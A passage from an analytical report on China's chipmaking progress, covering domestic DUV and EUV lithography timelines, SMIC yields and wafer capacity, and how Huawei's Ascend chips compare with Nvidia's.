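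ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) set this news against the June forecast, by then "barely a month old". But the mid-2030s date was for 7 nm production on a large scale, and Aishengna's customers are still validating its machines at 28 nm. The forecasters also knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production as early as 2027. They expected that machine to resemble the NXT:1950i, which they date to 2009. If the Aishengna machine is its equal, the sums change as follows:

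2026 + (2015 − 2009) = 2032

2026 + (2018 − 2009) = 2035

Both dates are a year earlier than before. A larger revision would need evidence about overlay and speed, and neither Aishengna nor its customers have published any. Reports that the machine can reach 7 nm, or in theory even 5 nm, with multipatterning are not enough to justify one. ASML's NXT:1950i and NXT:1980Di use the same wavelength and aperture, so they have the same optical limit, but the later 1980Di is better for 7 nm chips, mainly because it aligns the repeated exposures more accurately and works faster.

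Some coverage erred in the other direction. The headline of *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gave 2038 as the date for a viable 7 nm-capable machine. This is the latest of the four DUV dates in the June forecast, and it comes from the cruder method.

### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed the EUV prototype in December. A team of former ASML engineers had completed it in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. According to people with knowledge of the project, its main weakness is the optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those the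 German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Both dates are compatible with a forecast of large-scale production in 2037 to 2039, because even a first chip in 2030 would leave seven to nine years to build a production machine, test it in fabs and manufacture it in volume.

The forecast depends heavily on which ASML machine the prototype resembles. Analysts at the bank UBS studied Chinese patents on light sources and lasers and concluded that the country is about where ASML was in 2004, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. That is two to four years less advanced than in the June forecast. The same sum with different matches gives:

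| Chinese starting point | Matching ASML stage | Years from there to 5 nm production | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | First working prototype, 2001 | 19 | 2044 |
| 2026 patents | UBS's match, 2004 | 16 | 2042 |
| 2025 prototype | Early demonstration machine, 2006 | 14 | 2039 |
| 2025 prototype | Late demonstration machine, 2008 | 12 | 2037 |
| 2025 prototype | First full prototype, 2010 | 10 | 2035 |

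Matching the Shenzhen machine to the NXE:3100 is too generous, because the NXE:3100 was a complete machine with its own supply chain, while the Shenzhen team relies on salvaged and second-hand parts. A match with 2001 is harder to rule out, since a machine that produces light but no chips is at an early stage. The range of 2037 to 2039 therefore looks too narrow, especially on the late side.

### Light sources

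The light source has attracted the most publicity since then. A wafer needs a certain dose of light, so the source's power limits how many wafers a machine can expose in an hour. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 W. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up with roots at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype in Shanghai with just over 15 W (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). At a fortieth of the power, an exposure that takes 20 seconds with ASML's source would take more than 13 minutes. ASML already had 250 W in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026).

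Langdao's light source, like ASML's, fires a laser at a target to create a hot plasma that emits EUV light. Langdao's laser is 1,000 W. To produce 600 W of EUV light at the same efficiency, the company would need a 40,000 W laser and would have to keep the system stable and clean under that load. Its specifications list 100 hours of continuous operation. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own figures. Staff at the exhibition gave the estimate of three to five years to mass production, which covers only the light source.

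A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has built a more powerful source than Langdao's, reaching about 100 W with a different method that creates the plasma with an electric discharge. Another group, led by the former ASML researcher Lin Nan, converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial source needs roughly 5.5 percent. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) also reports that 90 percent of the components in Langdao's prototype are Chinese. If true, this would ease one of the dependencies that make the Shenzhen machine hard to copy.

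Developers have reasons to show such prototypes early. Kim Hyung-joon, a materials scientist at Seoul National University, says in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, which can also attract money. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University recalls in the same article that a Chinese DUV machine drew attention a few years ago, and says he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

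A more radical idea is to produce the light with a particle accelerator. Electrons circling in a ring give off light when magnets bend their path, but normally each electron radiates independently. In steady-state microbunching (SSMB), a laser keeps the electrons in bunches shorter than the wavelength of the light they emit, so the waves add up and the light becomes much stronger. A team at Tsinghua University leads this work and has reportedly secured money for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing. The ring would be 100 to 150 metres in circumference, so a chipmaker would have to plan its fab around it.

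TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* describes synchrotrons, the established type of ring-shaped light source, as useful for research but impractical for manufacturing. Accelerators may still prove useful in chipmaking, since the American company xLight is developing one to supply light to ASML's machines. For China, however, SSMB would solve only the problem of light-source power, leaving the mirrors, wafer stage and resist as difficult as before.

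### Whether China will move at ASML's pace

To reach large-scale EUV production by 2030, China would have to do in five years what took ASML and its customers 12 to 14, which is about two and a half times ASML's pace. Large-scale 7 nm production on domestic immersion machines by 2030 would require 1.6 to 2.2 times ASML's pace.

On a rough comparison, Chinese toolmakers have so far been no faster than ASML at getting from 248 nm to immersion machines, even though they knew from the start that immersion worked. ASML sold its first 248 nm machine in 1991 and shipped its first immersion machine 13 years later. SMEE sold its first 248 nm machine in 2011, and SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine 14 years later. But much of the Chinese progress has come since 2022, with Huawei's support and under pressure from export controls, so the current pace may be well above the average since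 2011.

Chinese engineers have several advantages over ASML at the same stage. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, and Chinese engineers can skip such dead ends. One reader of the AI Futures Project's forecast suggested using ASML's history to measure how much time this saves, which would be worthwhile because the saving could be anything from a few months to several years. The forecasters warn that knowing the right approach does not necessarily make the engineering easier.

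Former ASML staff bring knowledge that isn't in patents. China has offered foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. But each veteran knows only part of the machine. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. Much of the optical knowledge is at Zeiss rather than ASML.

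Foreign parts also speed up research, but they are a poor basis for production. In the Shenzhen project, about 100 recent graduates take apart components of ASML machines and learn to rebuild them, while cameras record each person's work. A team can build a prototype from parts bought at auction, but a factory needs hundreds of identical sets. According to Tom's Hardware, many critical components of Aishengna's immersion machines still come from Japan, and supplier delays have held output for 2026 to about five machines.

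Money is less of a constraint than it was for ASML. The latest round of China's national chip investment fund has 344 billion yuan ($48 billion), and lithography is one of its priorities. ASML's EUV programme cost a little over €6 billion. Chinese toolmakers can also count on demand. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese chipmakers could want more than 100 EUV machines a year, whereas ASML's early customers bought tens. But the state has funded lithography since 2002 with few results until recently. CSIS describes a pattern of duplicated projects and of funds stuck in politically backed ventures with no technical future. The state has reduced duplication in DUV by merging the teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, but this leaves fewer independent attempts.

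The weakness of Chinese suppliers is the best reason to expect a slower pace, at least for EUV. Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers were world leaders before they began work on EUV, while many of their Chinese counterparts have grown out of university laboratories. Chinese companies also supply less than 1 percent of the resist for immersion lithography, as James notes, and have barely begun research on EUV resists. A delay in any of these areas can hold up the whole machine, or leave it dependent on imports that a foreign government can stop.

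Chinese fabs' reluctance to use domestic lithography machines used to be another obstacle. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on. Zeyao argues in *China DUV Risks For ASML* that a financially rational fab would prefer ASML's machines even if the Chinese ones were free. This is plausible for a fab that has the choice, because a slow or inaccurate machine wastes expensive wafers and holds up all the other equipment. But SMIC can't choose freely, and the government now requires new fab capacity to get at least half its equipment from domestic makers. According to Nikkei Asia, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have already accepted significant yield losses from other kinds of domestic tools. Still, both are weaker development partners than TSMC, Samsung and Intel were for ASML, because low yields make it harder for engineers to tell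 whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or from another step.

Relying only on ASML's dates also ignores the possibility of failure. They show how long success with EUV took, but Nikon and Canon tried and gave up. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's forecast objected that the upper bound could just as well be "never". That is now hard to believe for immersion DUV, since Nikon also mastered the technology and Aishengna is delivering machines, but it is a serious possibility for EUV, at least for the project in Shenzhen.

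These points shift the DUV and EUV forecasts in different directions. For DUV, SMIC already has a 7 nm-class process ready for domestic machines and strong reasons to make them work, so the early 2030s are at least as likely as the mid-2030s. For EUV, I see no good evidence that the head start from ASML's knowledge outweighs the lack of optics and suppliers.

### What other forecasters mean

Most other forecasts concern different events, so they differ less from these dates than their headlines suggest. UBS thinks Chinese companies will be building immersion DUV machines in large numbers within two to five years of September 2026, so between 2028 and 2031. This can be consistent with the later June forecast, because a company could build many 28 nm-class machines by 2030 and still need several years to make them good enough for 7 nm chips. For EUV, UBS expects no viable Chinese alternative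 within a decade, so none before 2036.

Fouquet's estimate is the most widely quoted, but it is also one of the least clear. In 2024 he told a Dutch newspaper that the ban on EUV exports would leave China "10 to 15 years behind the West", according to a machine translation in Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking*. That means China would have EUV production in 2029 to 2034 if he was counting from 2019, when TSMC and Samsung began theirs, or in 2034 to 2039 if he was counting from the interview. According to 凤凰网's *对华禁售EUV光刻机 美欧成最大输家* (2026), the head of Zeiss's semiconductor business said in September 2026 that it was reasonable to assume a Chinese EUV machine was about 15 years away, which gives about 2041. But he admitted that outsiders can hardly judge the state of Chinese research.

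Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who is among the more optimistic about China, predicted in March 2026 that it would have fully indigenous DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. His EUV prediction is compatible with large-scale production in the late 2030s, because ASML's pre-commercial period lasted 13 years. His DUV prediction is stricter than UBS's forecast in one respect, since a fully indigenous machine couldn't contain any Japanese parts.

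The wording matters just as much in forecasting tournaments and surveys. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks when China will make a "fully functional EUV lithography machine", and a single laboratory prototype might qualify. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about immersion DUV, but when one participant wrote, before the 2024 US election, the question's deadline was only 16 months away. Forecasts over such a short period reveal little about the 2030s. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research group, asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, which is a higher standard than SMIC needs. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese machines were unlikely to compete with ASML's but would be "good enough for China". He would not say whether that would take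 5, 10 or 15 years.

Chinese industry insiders have set goals that fit the June forecast rather well. In a journal article on the five-year plan that runs to 2030, a group of academics and executives proposed stable production at 14 nm and trial operation of a 7 nm line with only domestic equipment. If the industry met these goals on time, large-scale 7 nm production would follow in the early 2030s.

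### From a first machine to a fleet

A handful of machines makes little difference to a country's chip output. Aishengna's five for 2026 are less than 4 percent of the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML delivers in a typical year. If Aishengna delivers 20 machines in 2027 and each year after, it will take until 2035 to match the 180 or so DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024. If it doubles its output every year after 2027, it will pass 180 in total in 2030. If its machines are half as fast as ASML's, it will need 360 for the same effect, and would reach that total in 2031 with yearly doubling or in 2044 at 20 a year.

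Domestic machines could become useful before they can print the densest layers. Some wiring layers of SMIC's N+3 process have a pitch of about 80 nm and need only one exposure. If Aishengna's machine can print these layers reliably, SMIC can use it for them and keep its ASML machines for the layers that need multipatterning. Chinese immersion machines might then add to the output of 7 nm-class chips around 2030, some years before they meet the AI Futures Project's milestone.

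The wait for EUV is much longer. ASML released its first EUV machine for volume production in 2017, and on the forecast's assumptions China would have a comparable one between 2034 and 2036. If the Chinese manufacturer delivered 5 machines in the first year and 20 in the second, then doubled its output every year, China would have about 145 machines in total by the end of the fourth year and about 300 by the end of the fifth, which would fall between 2038 and 2040. ASML has already shipped hundreds. Few suppliers could grow that fast, especially in optics, where even Zeiss needs months to make a mirror. Meanwhile, ASML is shipping its next generation of EUV machines to TSMC and Intel. These print finer features and cost about $350 million each.

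## Yield and wafer capacity: from a working process to volume production

Until domestic lithography machines are available in large numbers, SMIC has to increase its output of AI chips with imported machines and its existing processes. That output depends on how many wafers it can start each month and how many of the dies work. SMIC publishes neither figure for its 7 nm-class lines, and outside estimates of monthly wafer starts differ by more than a factor of two. On moderate assumptions, Huawei's expected output of AI chips in 2026 requires only about 6,000 wafers a month, so a wafer shortage probably hurts China's smaller chip designers more than Huawei.

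### Why large dies fail more often

A working process is ready for volume production only when enough dies on each wafer work for the chips to be worth making. A speck of dust or a misaligned cut can ruin a die, and a large die is a bigger target than a small one. The simplest yield model assumes that defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die of area A then catches A × D defects on average, and the chance that it catches none is:

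yield = exp(−A × D)

Epoch AI estimates defect density from the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip with a 137 mm² die, assuming that 70 percent of the dies work. This gives −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or 0.26 defects per cm². At the same density, an 800 mm² die, close to the largest the equipment allows, has a yield of exp(−8 × 0.26), or about 12 percent. The yield is lower because the larger die covers the area of 5.84 phone dies and all of that area must be free of defects, which has a probability of 0.70^5.84, or about 0.12.

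A large die also wastes more of the wafer's round edge. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter d is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A). With both effects included, a 300 mm wafer gives:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies | Yield with half the defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 | 84% |
| Ascend 950 (one of two) | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 | 59% |
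| Ascend 910C (one of two) | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 | 42% |
| Near the size limit | 800 | 64 | 12% | 8 | 35% |

Halving the defects raises the output of phone dies by a fifth but nearly triples the output of the largest dies (last column). This difference is why a foundry can sell phone chips from a process that is still unsuitable for AI chips.

The model underestimates how many large dies can be sold. Real defects tend to cluster, so several may hit one die and leave neighbouring dies intact. Designers can also switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks switched on.

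The defect density is the larger uncertainty, because the 70 percent is an assumption. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, an opinion column by a pseudonymous writer, puts SMIC's 2025 yield at just over 50 percent but gives no die size. The yield of a 400 mm² die would be only 13 percent if half of the phone-sized dies worked, but 66 percent if half of the 910C's 665 mm² dies did.

### From wafers to finished chips

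The Ascend 910C of 2025 has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

Suppose SMIC gives 10,000 wafers a month to the Ascend 950:

1. Over a year it starts 10,000 × 12 = 120,000 wafers.
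2. With 143 dies on each, that makes 17.2 million dies.
3. At a yield of 35 percent, 6.1 million of them work.
4. Each chip needs two, so there are enough for 3.0 million chips.
5. If 80 percent survive packaging, Huawei has 2.4 million finished chips.

The 80 percent is the packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's earlier chips. The same wafers would give only about 680,000 of the 910C. A 950 is equivalent to about half an H100, compared with a little under 0.8 for a 910C, but its smaller dies still give Huawei more than twice as much computing power per wafer. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes combining smaller dies through advanced packaging as a way for China to offset its weaker processes.

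New capacity takes months to show up in chip sales, because every wafer has to pass through the fab, testing and packaging. A line that SMIC completes in December therefore adds almost nothing to that year's output, even though it counts in full towards year-end capacity.

### Estimates of SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and denser chips at 45,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has also published a figure of about 50,000 for 2025.

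TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that Nikkei's sources gave a much lower number in February 2026, below 20,000 wafers a month for all Chinese fabs at these nodes. The national target was 100,000 within one to two years, and some sources spoke of another 500,000 by 2030.

It is unclear whether UBS's figures measure China's total capacity or what its fabs add each year. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* takes them to mean that China had capacity for 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, including 22 and 28 nm chips. If so, the 7 nm share would be well below SemiAnalysis's estimate. But the sentence it quotes from UBS is about "capacity expansion", so the numbers may be annual additions. That reading fits better with UBS's other figure, a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 wafers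 a month by the end of 2027.

| Estimate | What it covers | 2025 or early 2026 | End of 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and denser | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei | All of China, 7 and 5 nm class | under 20,000 | no figure | 100,000 by early 2028 (target) |
| 钛媒体 | SMIC's N+2 process | no figure | 70,000 (target) | no figure |

The two figures may differ partly because Nikkei's is for output, while SemiAnalysis estimates capacity, which can include lines that are still starting up.

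SMIC's accounts can be used to roughly check estimates of its 7 nm growth. The company reports its capacity in 200 mm wafers, and 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) gives 1.117 million a month for the third quarter of 2026. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so this equals about 496,000 of the larger wafers. SMIC planned to add about 40,000 of those in 2026 over all its processes. Growth from 45,000 to 60,000 at 7 nm would take 15,000 of the 40,000, which is plausible. In August 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC would double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. That would take more than the whole expansion if SMIC started from 45,000, or half of it if SMIC started from 20,000.

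The check doesn't cover production lines that SMIC doesn't count as its own. In the third quarter SMIC put $1.31 billion into associated companies, more than the $1.09 billion it invested in its own plant and equipment, and didn't disclose which companies received the money.

Hua Hong, the foundry group to which SMIC is licensing its processes, adds little capacity so far. Its output should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The same article puts TSMC's total, including older processes, at about 1.3 million wafers a month. SMIC's 7 nm-class lines, at 60,000 a month, would be less than a twentieth of that, and the wafers from TSMC's newest lines carry about twice as many transistors per square millimetre.

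### SMIC's results in 2026

SMIC's fabs ran at 97.3 percent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7 percent in the second, and revenue reached a record $3.19 billion. Revenue per wafer was about 11 percent higher than a year earlier, by 凤凰网财经's calculation, although some of the increase came from a more expensive mix of products. SMIC expects revenue to grow by 4 to 6 percent in the fourth quarter, with about half of the growth coming from higher prices, according to 第一财经's *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026).

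These results are weak evidence of a shortage at 7 nm. Even at 60,000 wafers a month, the 7 nm-class lines would be only about 12 percent of SMIC's capacity. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the growth to the chips that surround an AI processor, such as power-management, controller and speciality memory chips. Foundries make most of these on older processes. One type of power-management chip had sold out until the end of 2027, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026).

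The full fabs may matter more for future yields. SMIC had planned to run at about 95 percent of capacity and keep the rest for research and development. In the third quarter it started fewer engineering wafers to make room for rush orders. Engineers use these wafers to track down defects and develop new processes, so a foundry that keeps cutting them sells more wafers now but improves more slowly. Zhao did not specify which lines were affected, and a single quarter of cuts would do little harm.

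### Who gets the wafers

Some 15 Chinese chip designers are competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). The column in 钛媒体 has the most specific account of how that capacity is divided. It puts Huawei's share of N+2 capacity in 2026 at 43 percent, secured by a five-year contract, and that of Cambricon, another designer of AI chips, at 9 to 11 percent. Alibaba's chip unit gets perhaps 5 to 8 percent, and start-ups such as Biren and Moore Threads share the rest. The columnist thinks politics shapes this order more than price, and cites national priorities, state shareholders and the local governments that have invested in SMIC's fabs.

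The column is a poor source for exact shares. It gives Huawei 15,000 wafers a month and Cambricon 3,000 to 4,000, which match its stated percentages only if the total is about 35,000. That is half of the 70,000 that the columnist says SMIC is dividing up. The 70,000 is a target for the end of 2026, so the shares may refer to an earlier or average capacity, but the column doesn't explain this. The column also treats N+2 as the only process that matters for AI chips, while Epoch AI places the Ascend 950 on N+3.

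The 15,000 wafers are still plausible for Huawei if they include phone chips. If the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 were all 950s, they would take about 6,200 wafers a month at a 35 percent yield. Thirty million phone chips a year, at 321 working dies per wafer, would take another 7,800, for a total of about 14,000 a month.

Phone chips therefore compete with AI chips for SMIC's capacity. Patel and colleagues explain that SMIC gave the Ascend only a small part of that capacity in 2025 because small phone dies were better business. They think this could change quickly. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still buy processors made by TSMC, so China could shift more of SMIC's lines to AI chips without running out of phones. Huawei would have to give up phone sales, since it has no legal access to TSMC.

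### Huawei's own fabs

Huawei is also trying to depend less on SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei and its affiliates spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost none. According to the Financial Times report relayed by TrendForce, three plants would make Huawei's AI chips, with one due to start production by the end of 2025 and two in 2026. Their combined output at full capacity could exceed that of SMIC's comparable lines at the time of the report.

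So far there is little sign of that output. Tom's Hardware, covering Nikkei's report of early 2026, still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm-class chips. It said two Huawei-linked firms, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, were at the pilot-line stage. The phone chip that Huawei launched in October 2026 apparently also uses SMIC's processes. The new plants may be late, or they may be making chips that nobody has yet taken apart. A new fab with new staff would probably start with a higher defect density than SMIC's, which would reduce yield most for large AI dies.

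Ownership of these plants is also disputed. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) repeats a claim that Huawei controls 11 fabs through state-owned fronts, which Huawei denies. Some of the reported projects would make memory rather than logic. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, describes one in Shenzhen that involves the memory maker SwaySure and has government backing. Counting every Huawei-linked plant as future capacity for AI logic would therefore overstate that capacity.

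### The imported machines

All of this expansion relies on ASML's immersion DUV machines, because domestic ones are still few and unproven. According to Patel and colleagues, some SMIC sites could still import the NXT:1980 series in 2025. New American controls also usually exempt Japanese and Dutch suppliers, whose governments follow about six months later or not at all, which gives Chinese fabs time to order years' worth of equipment. When the allied governments do act, their rules don't cover re-exports, so a restricted machine can still reach China through another country.

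By a rough calculation, SMIC would need about 17 immersion lithography machines to process 60,000 wafers a month. This assumes that each machine makes 200 exposures an hour around the clock, or 144,000 in a 30-day month, and that each wafer takes 40 immersion exposures, so one machine can handle 3,600 wafers a month. Growing from 45,000 to 80,000 wafers a month would take about ten additional machines. Downtime and test wafers could double these numbers, but they would still be small compared with the 180 or so DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024. Many of those machines went to memory makers and to fabs for older chips, and not all are accurate enough for the finest layers.

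Lithography alone is thus unlikely to stop SMIC from reaching 80,000 wafers a month. But meeting the target of another 500,000 by 2030 would take about 140 machines on the same assumptions, more than ASML delivers worldwide in a typical year.

In 2026 SMIC's problem was assembling complete production lines. Tom's Hardware reported that Zhao told investors SMIC had bought some key machines in advance but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so those machines might not form working lines that year. In November he said that delivery times had lengthened worldwide and some dates were uncertain, but that the year's planned expansion would go ahead. A fab needs etching, deposition and measuring equipment in the right proportions, and multipatterning needs more of all three. Controls on any of these can leave an expensive lithography machine idle.

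### Whether logic or memory limits output

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of the year and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit Huawei's production instead. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, but expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips in total. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited memory. They also pointed to trade talks in which China asked the US to relax the controls on HBM but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

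By the summer of 2026, the trade press was emphasising wafer capacity. Liang and Li called SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips. The columnist in 钛媒体 put demand for Chinese AI chips at 4.2 million a year and SMIC's maximum supply at 2.6 million.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Liang and Li compare manufacturing with design, and wafers can be scarcer than good designs even if memory is scarcer than wafers. Timing also matters, because Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, and Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out by about June 2026. After that, SMIC had to supply nearly everything, just as more designers were asking for wafers.

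What remains of the disagreement turns mostly on yield and capacity. These are the wafers needed each month if every chip resembles the Ascend 950, for the three yields worked out above:

| Yield of a 400 mm² die | Wafers for 1.5 million chips a year | Wafers for 4.2 million chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 3,300 | 9,300 |
| 35% | 6,200 | 17,300 |
| 13% | 16,500 | 46,300 |

With 60,000 wafers a month, SMIC could meet all the demand even at the lowest yield and have some capacity left for phones. With fewer than 20,000, it would have to stop making almost all phone chips to meet the demand at a 35 percent yield, and at 13 percent it could barely supply Huawei's AI chips. SemiAnalysis's conclusion therefore follows if its capacity estimate is about right, but if Nikkei's estimate is about right, so is the trade press.

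Some of SemiAnalysis's estimates are too generous. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies per month, but that many wafers would hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even at perfect yield. At an 18 percent yield, 20,000 wafers a month would produce about 3.4 million working dies a year. The 5 million 910Cs would take 73,500 wafers a month at that yield, more than the 60,000 that the same analysts forecast for SMIC. Huawei has since switched to smaller dies, which makes their case easier to support, since 5 million 950s would take about 20,600 wafers a month.

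Huawei's product choices suggest a shortage of memory more than of wafers. Epoch AI expects about half of the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 to be a version of the 950 with slower memory that doesn't depend on the HBM supply. Huawei probably wouldn't pair scarce logic dies with inferior memory if it had enough HBM for all of them. The smaller dies are weaker evidence of a wafer shortage, because they also save money when wafers are plentiful.

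The smaller designers, by contrast, have no long contract with SMIC and can miss a product generation while they wait for a production slot. The column in 钛媒体 describes a chief executive, given an invented name, whose finished design waited for a slot that SMIC kept postponing. It also reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered from the little-known Iluvatar CoreX because Huawei couldn't deliver. Huawei's failure to deliver could reflect a shortage of either wafers or memory, but a design that can't get a production slot is short of wafers. If the chief executive's story is typical, SMIC's capacity already limits many of these smaller firms, while memory limits Huawei.

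Better evidence would come from inventories and from what happens as memory supply grows. If Huawei has finished logic dies waiting for HBM, memory is the bottleneck. If Chinese memory output rises in 2027 and Ascend output doesn't rise with it, the bottleneck has moved to SMIC. Epoch AI notes that Huawei could also move the bottleneck to SMIC by putting more logic beside each gigabyte of memory. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that Zhao expects the supply of memory for AI to roughly match demand after mid-2028, while computing chips may stay scarce. He was describing the industry as a whole, and a foundry executive benefits when customers expect shortages.

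## Making up for a weaker process with packaging, stacked logic, large clusters and software

Huawei is trying to compensate for SMIC's weaker process by putting more silicon in each package, stacking logic dies, joining thousands of chips into one system and improving its software. These methods bring its chips fairly close to Nvidia's for running models. For training, one current Nvidia chip still does the work of roughly eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Nvidia can use most of the same methods with denser silicon.

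### The claim that systems can replace a denser node

Huawei calls its approach "Tau Scaling". Epoch AI explains that tau is the time a system needs to compute and move data. Chips often sit idle waiting for data, so shortening the wait can speed up the system without smaller transistors. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) lists stacked logic, large clusters and in-house memory as Huawei's means of narrowing the gap.

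Some analysts think this approach has already worked. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* places Huawei two generations behind Nvidia per chip but possibly ahead in whole systems. It repeats a comparison in which the Atlas 950, a Huawei system of up to 8,192 chips, has 6.7 times the computing power and 15 times the memory of the Nvidia rack due at about the same time.

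But the Nvidia rack has only 72 chips, so Huawei uses 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power. On these figures, each Nvidia chip has about 17 times the computing power of an Ascend. The Atlas also fills 160 racks and takes up about 1,000 square metres. A large enough system will outperform a small one even if its chips are much weaker, so a useful comparison must be per chip, per watt or per dollar.

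### The Ascend and Nvidia roadmaps

Huawei now makes two versions of each Ascend generation. The PR version is for prefill, when a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. The DT version has faster memory for training and decoding, when the model writes its answer.

The table gives speeds in PFLOP/s (thousands of trillions of operations per second) and memory bandwidth in TB/s (trillions of bytes per second). The figures for the 960 and later Ascends come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and most of the others come from Epoch AI.

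| Chip | Date | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | none (0.75 at 16 bits) | none | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 |
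| Ascend 990 | 2030 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 | none | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B200 | late 2024 | 4.5 | about 9 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 5 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | no figure | about 35 | 22 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027–28 | no figure | about 38 (estimate) | about 31 (estimate) |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

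The 8-bit speeds of the B200 and B300 are twice the 16-bit speeds given in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Rubin's 4-bit speed follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's lead over the Ascend 950 would grow to 17.5 times.

The B300's lead is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, so the B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, compared with nearly seven times as much per chip. The two are level in memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT, so both per-dollar comparisons are rough.

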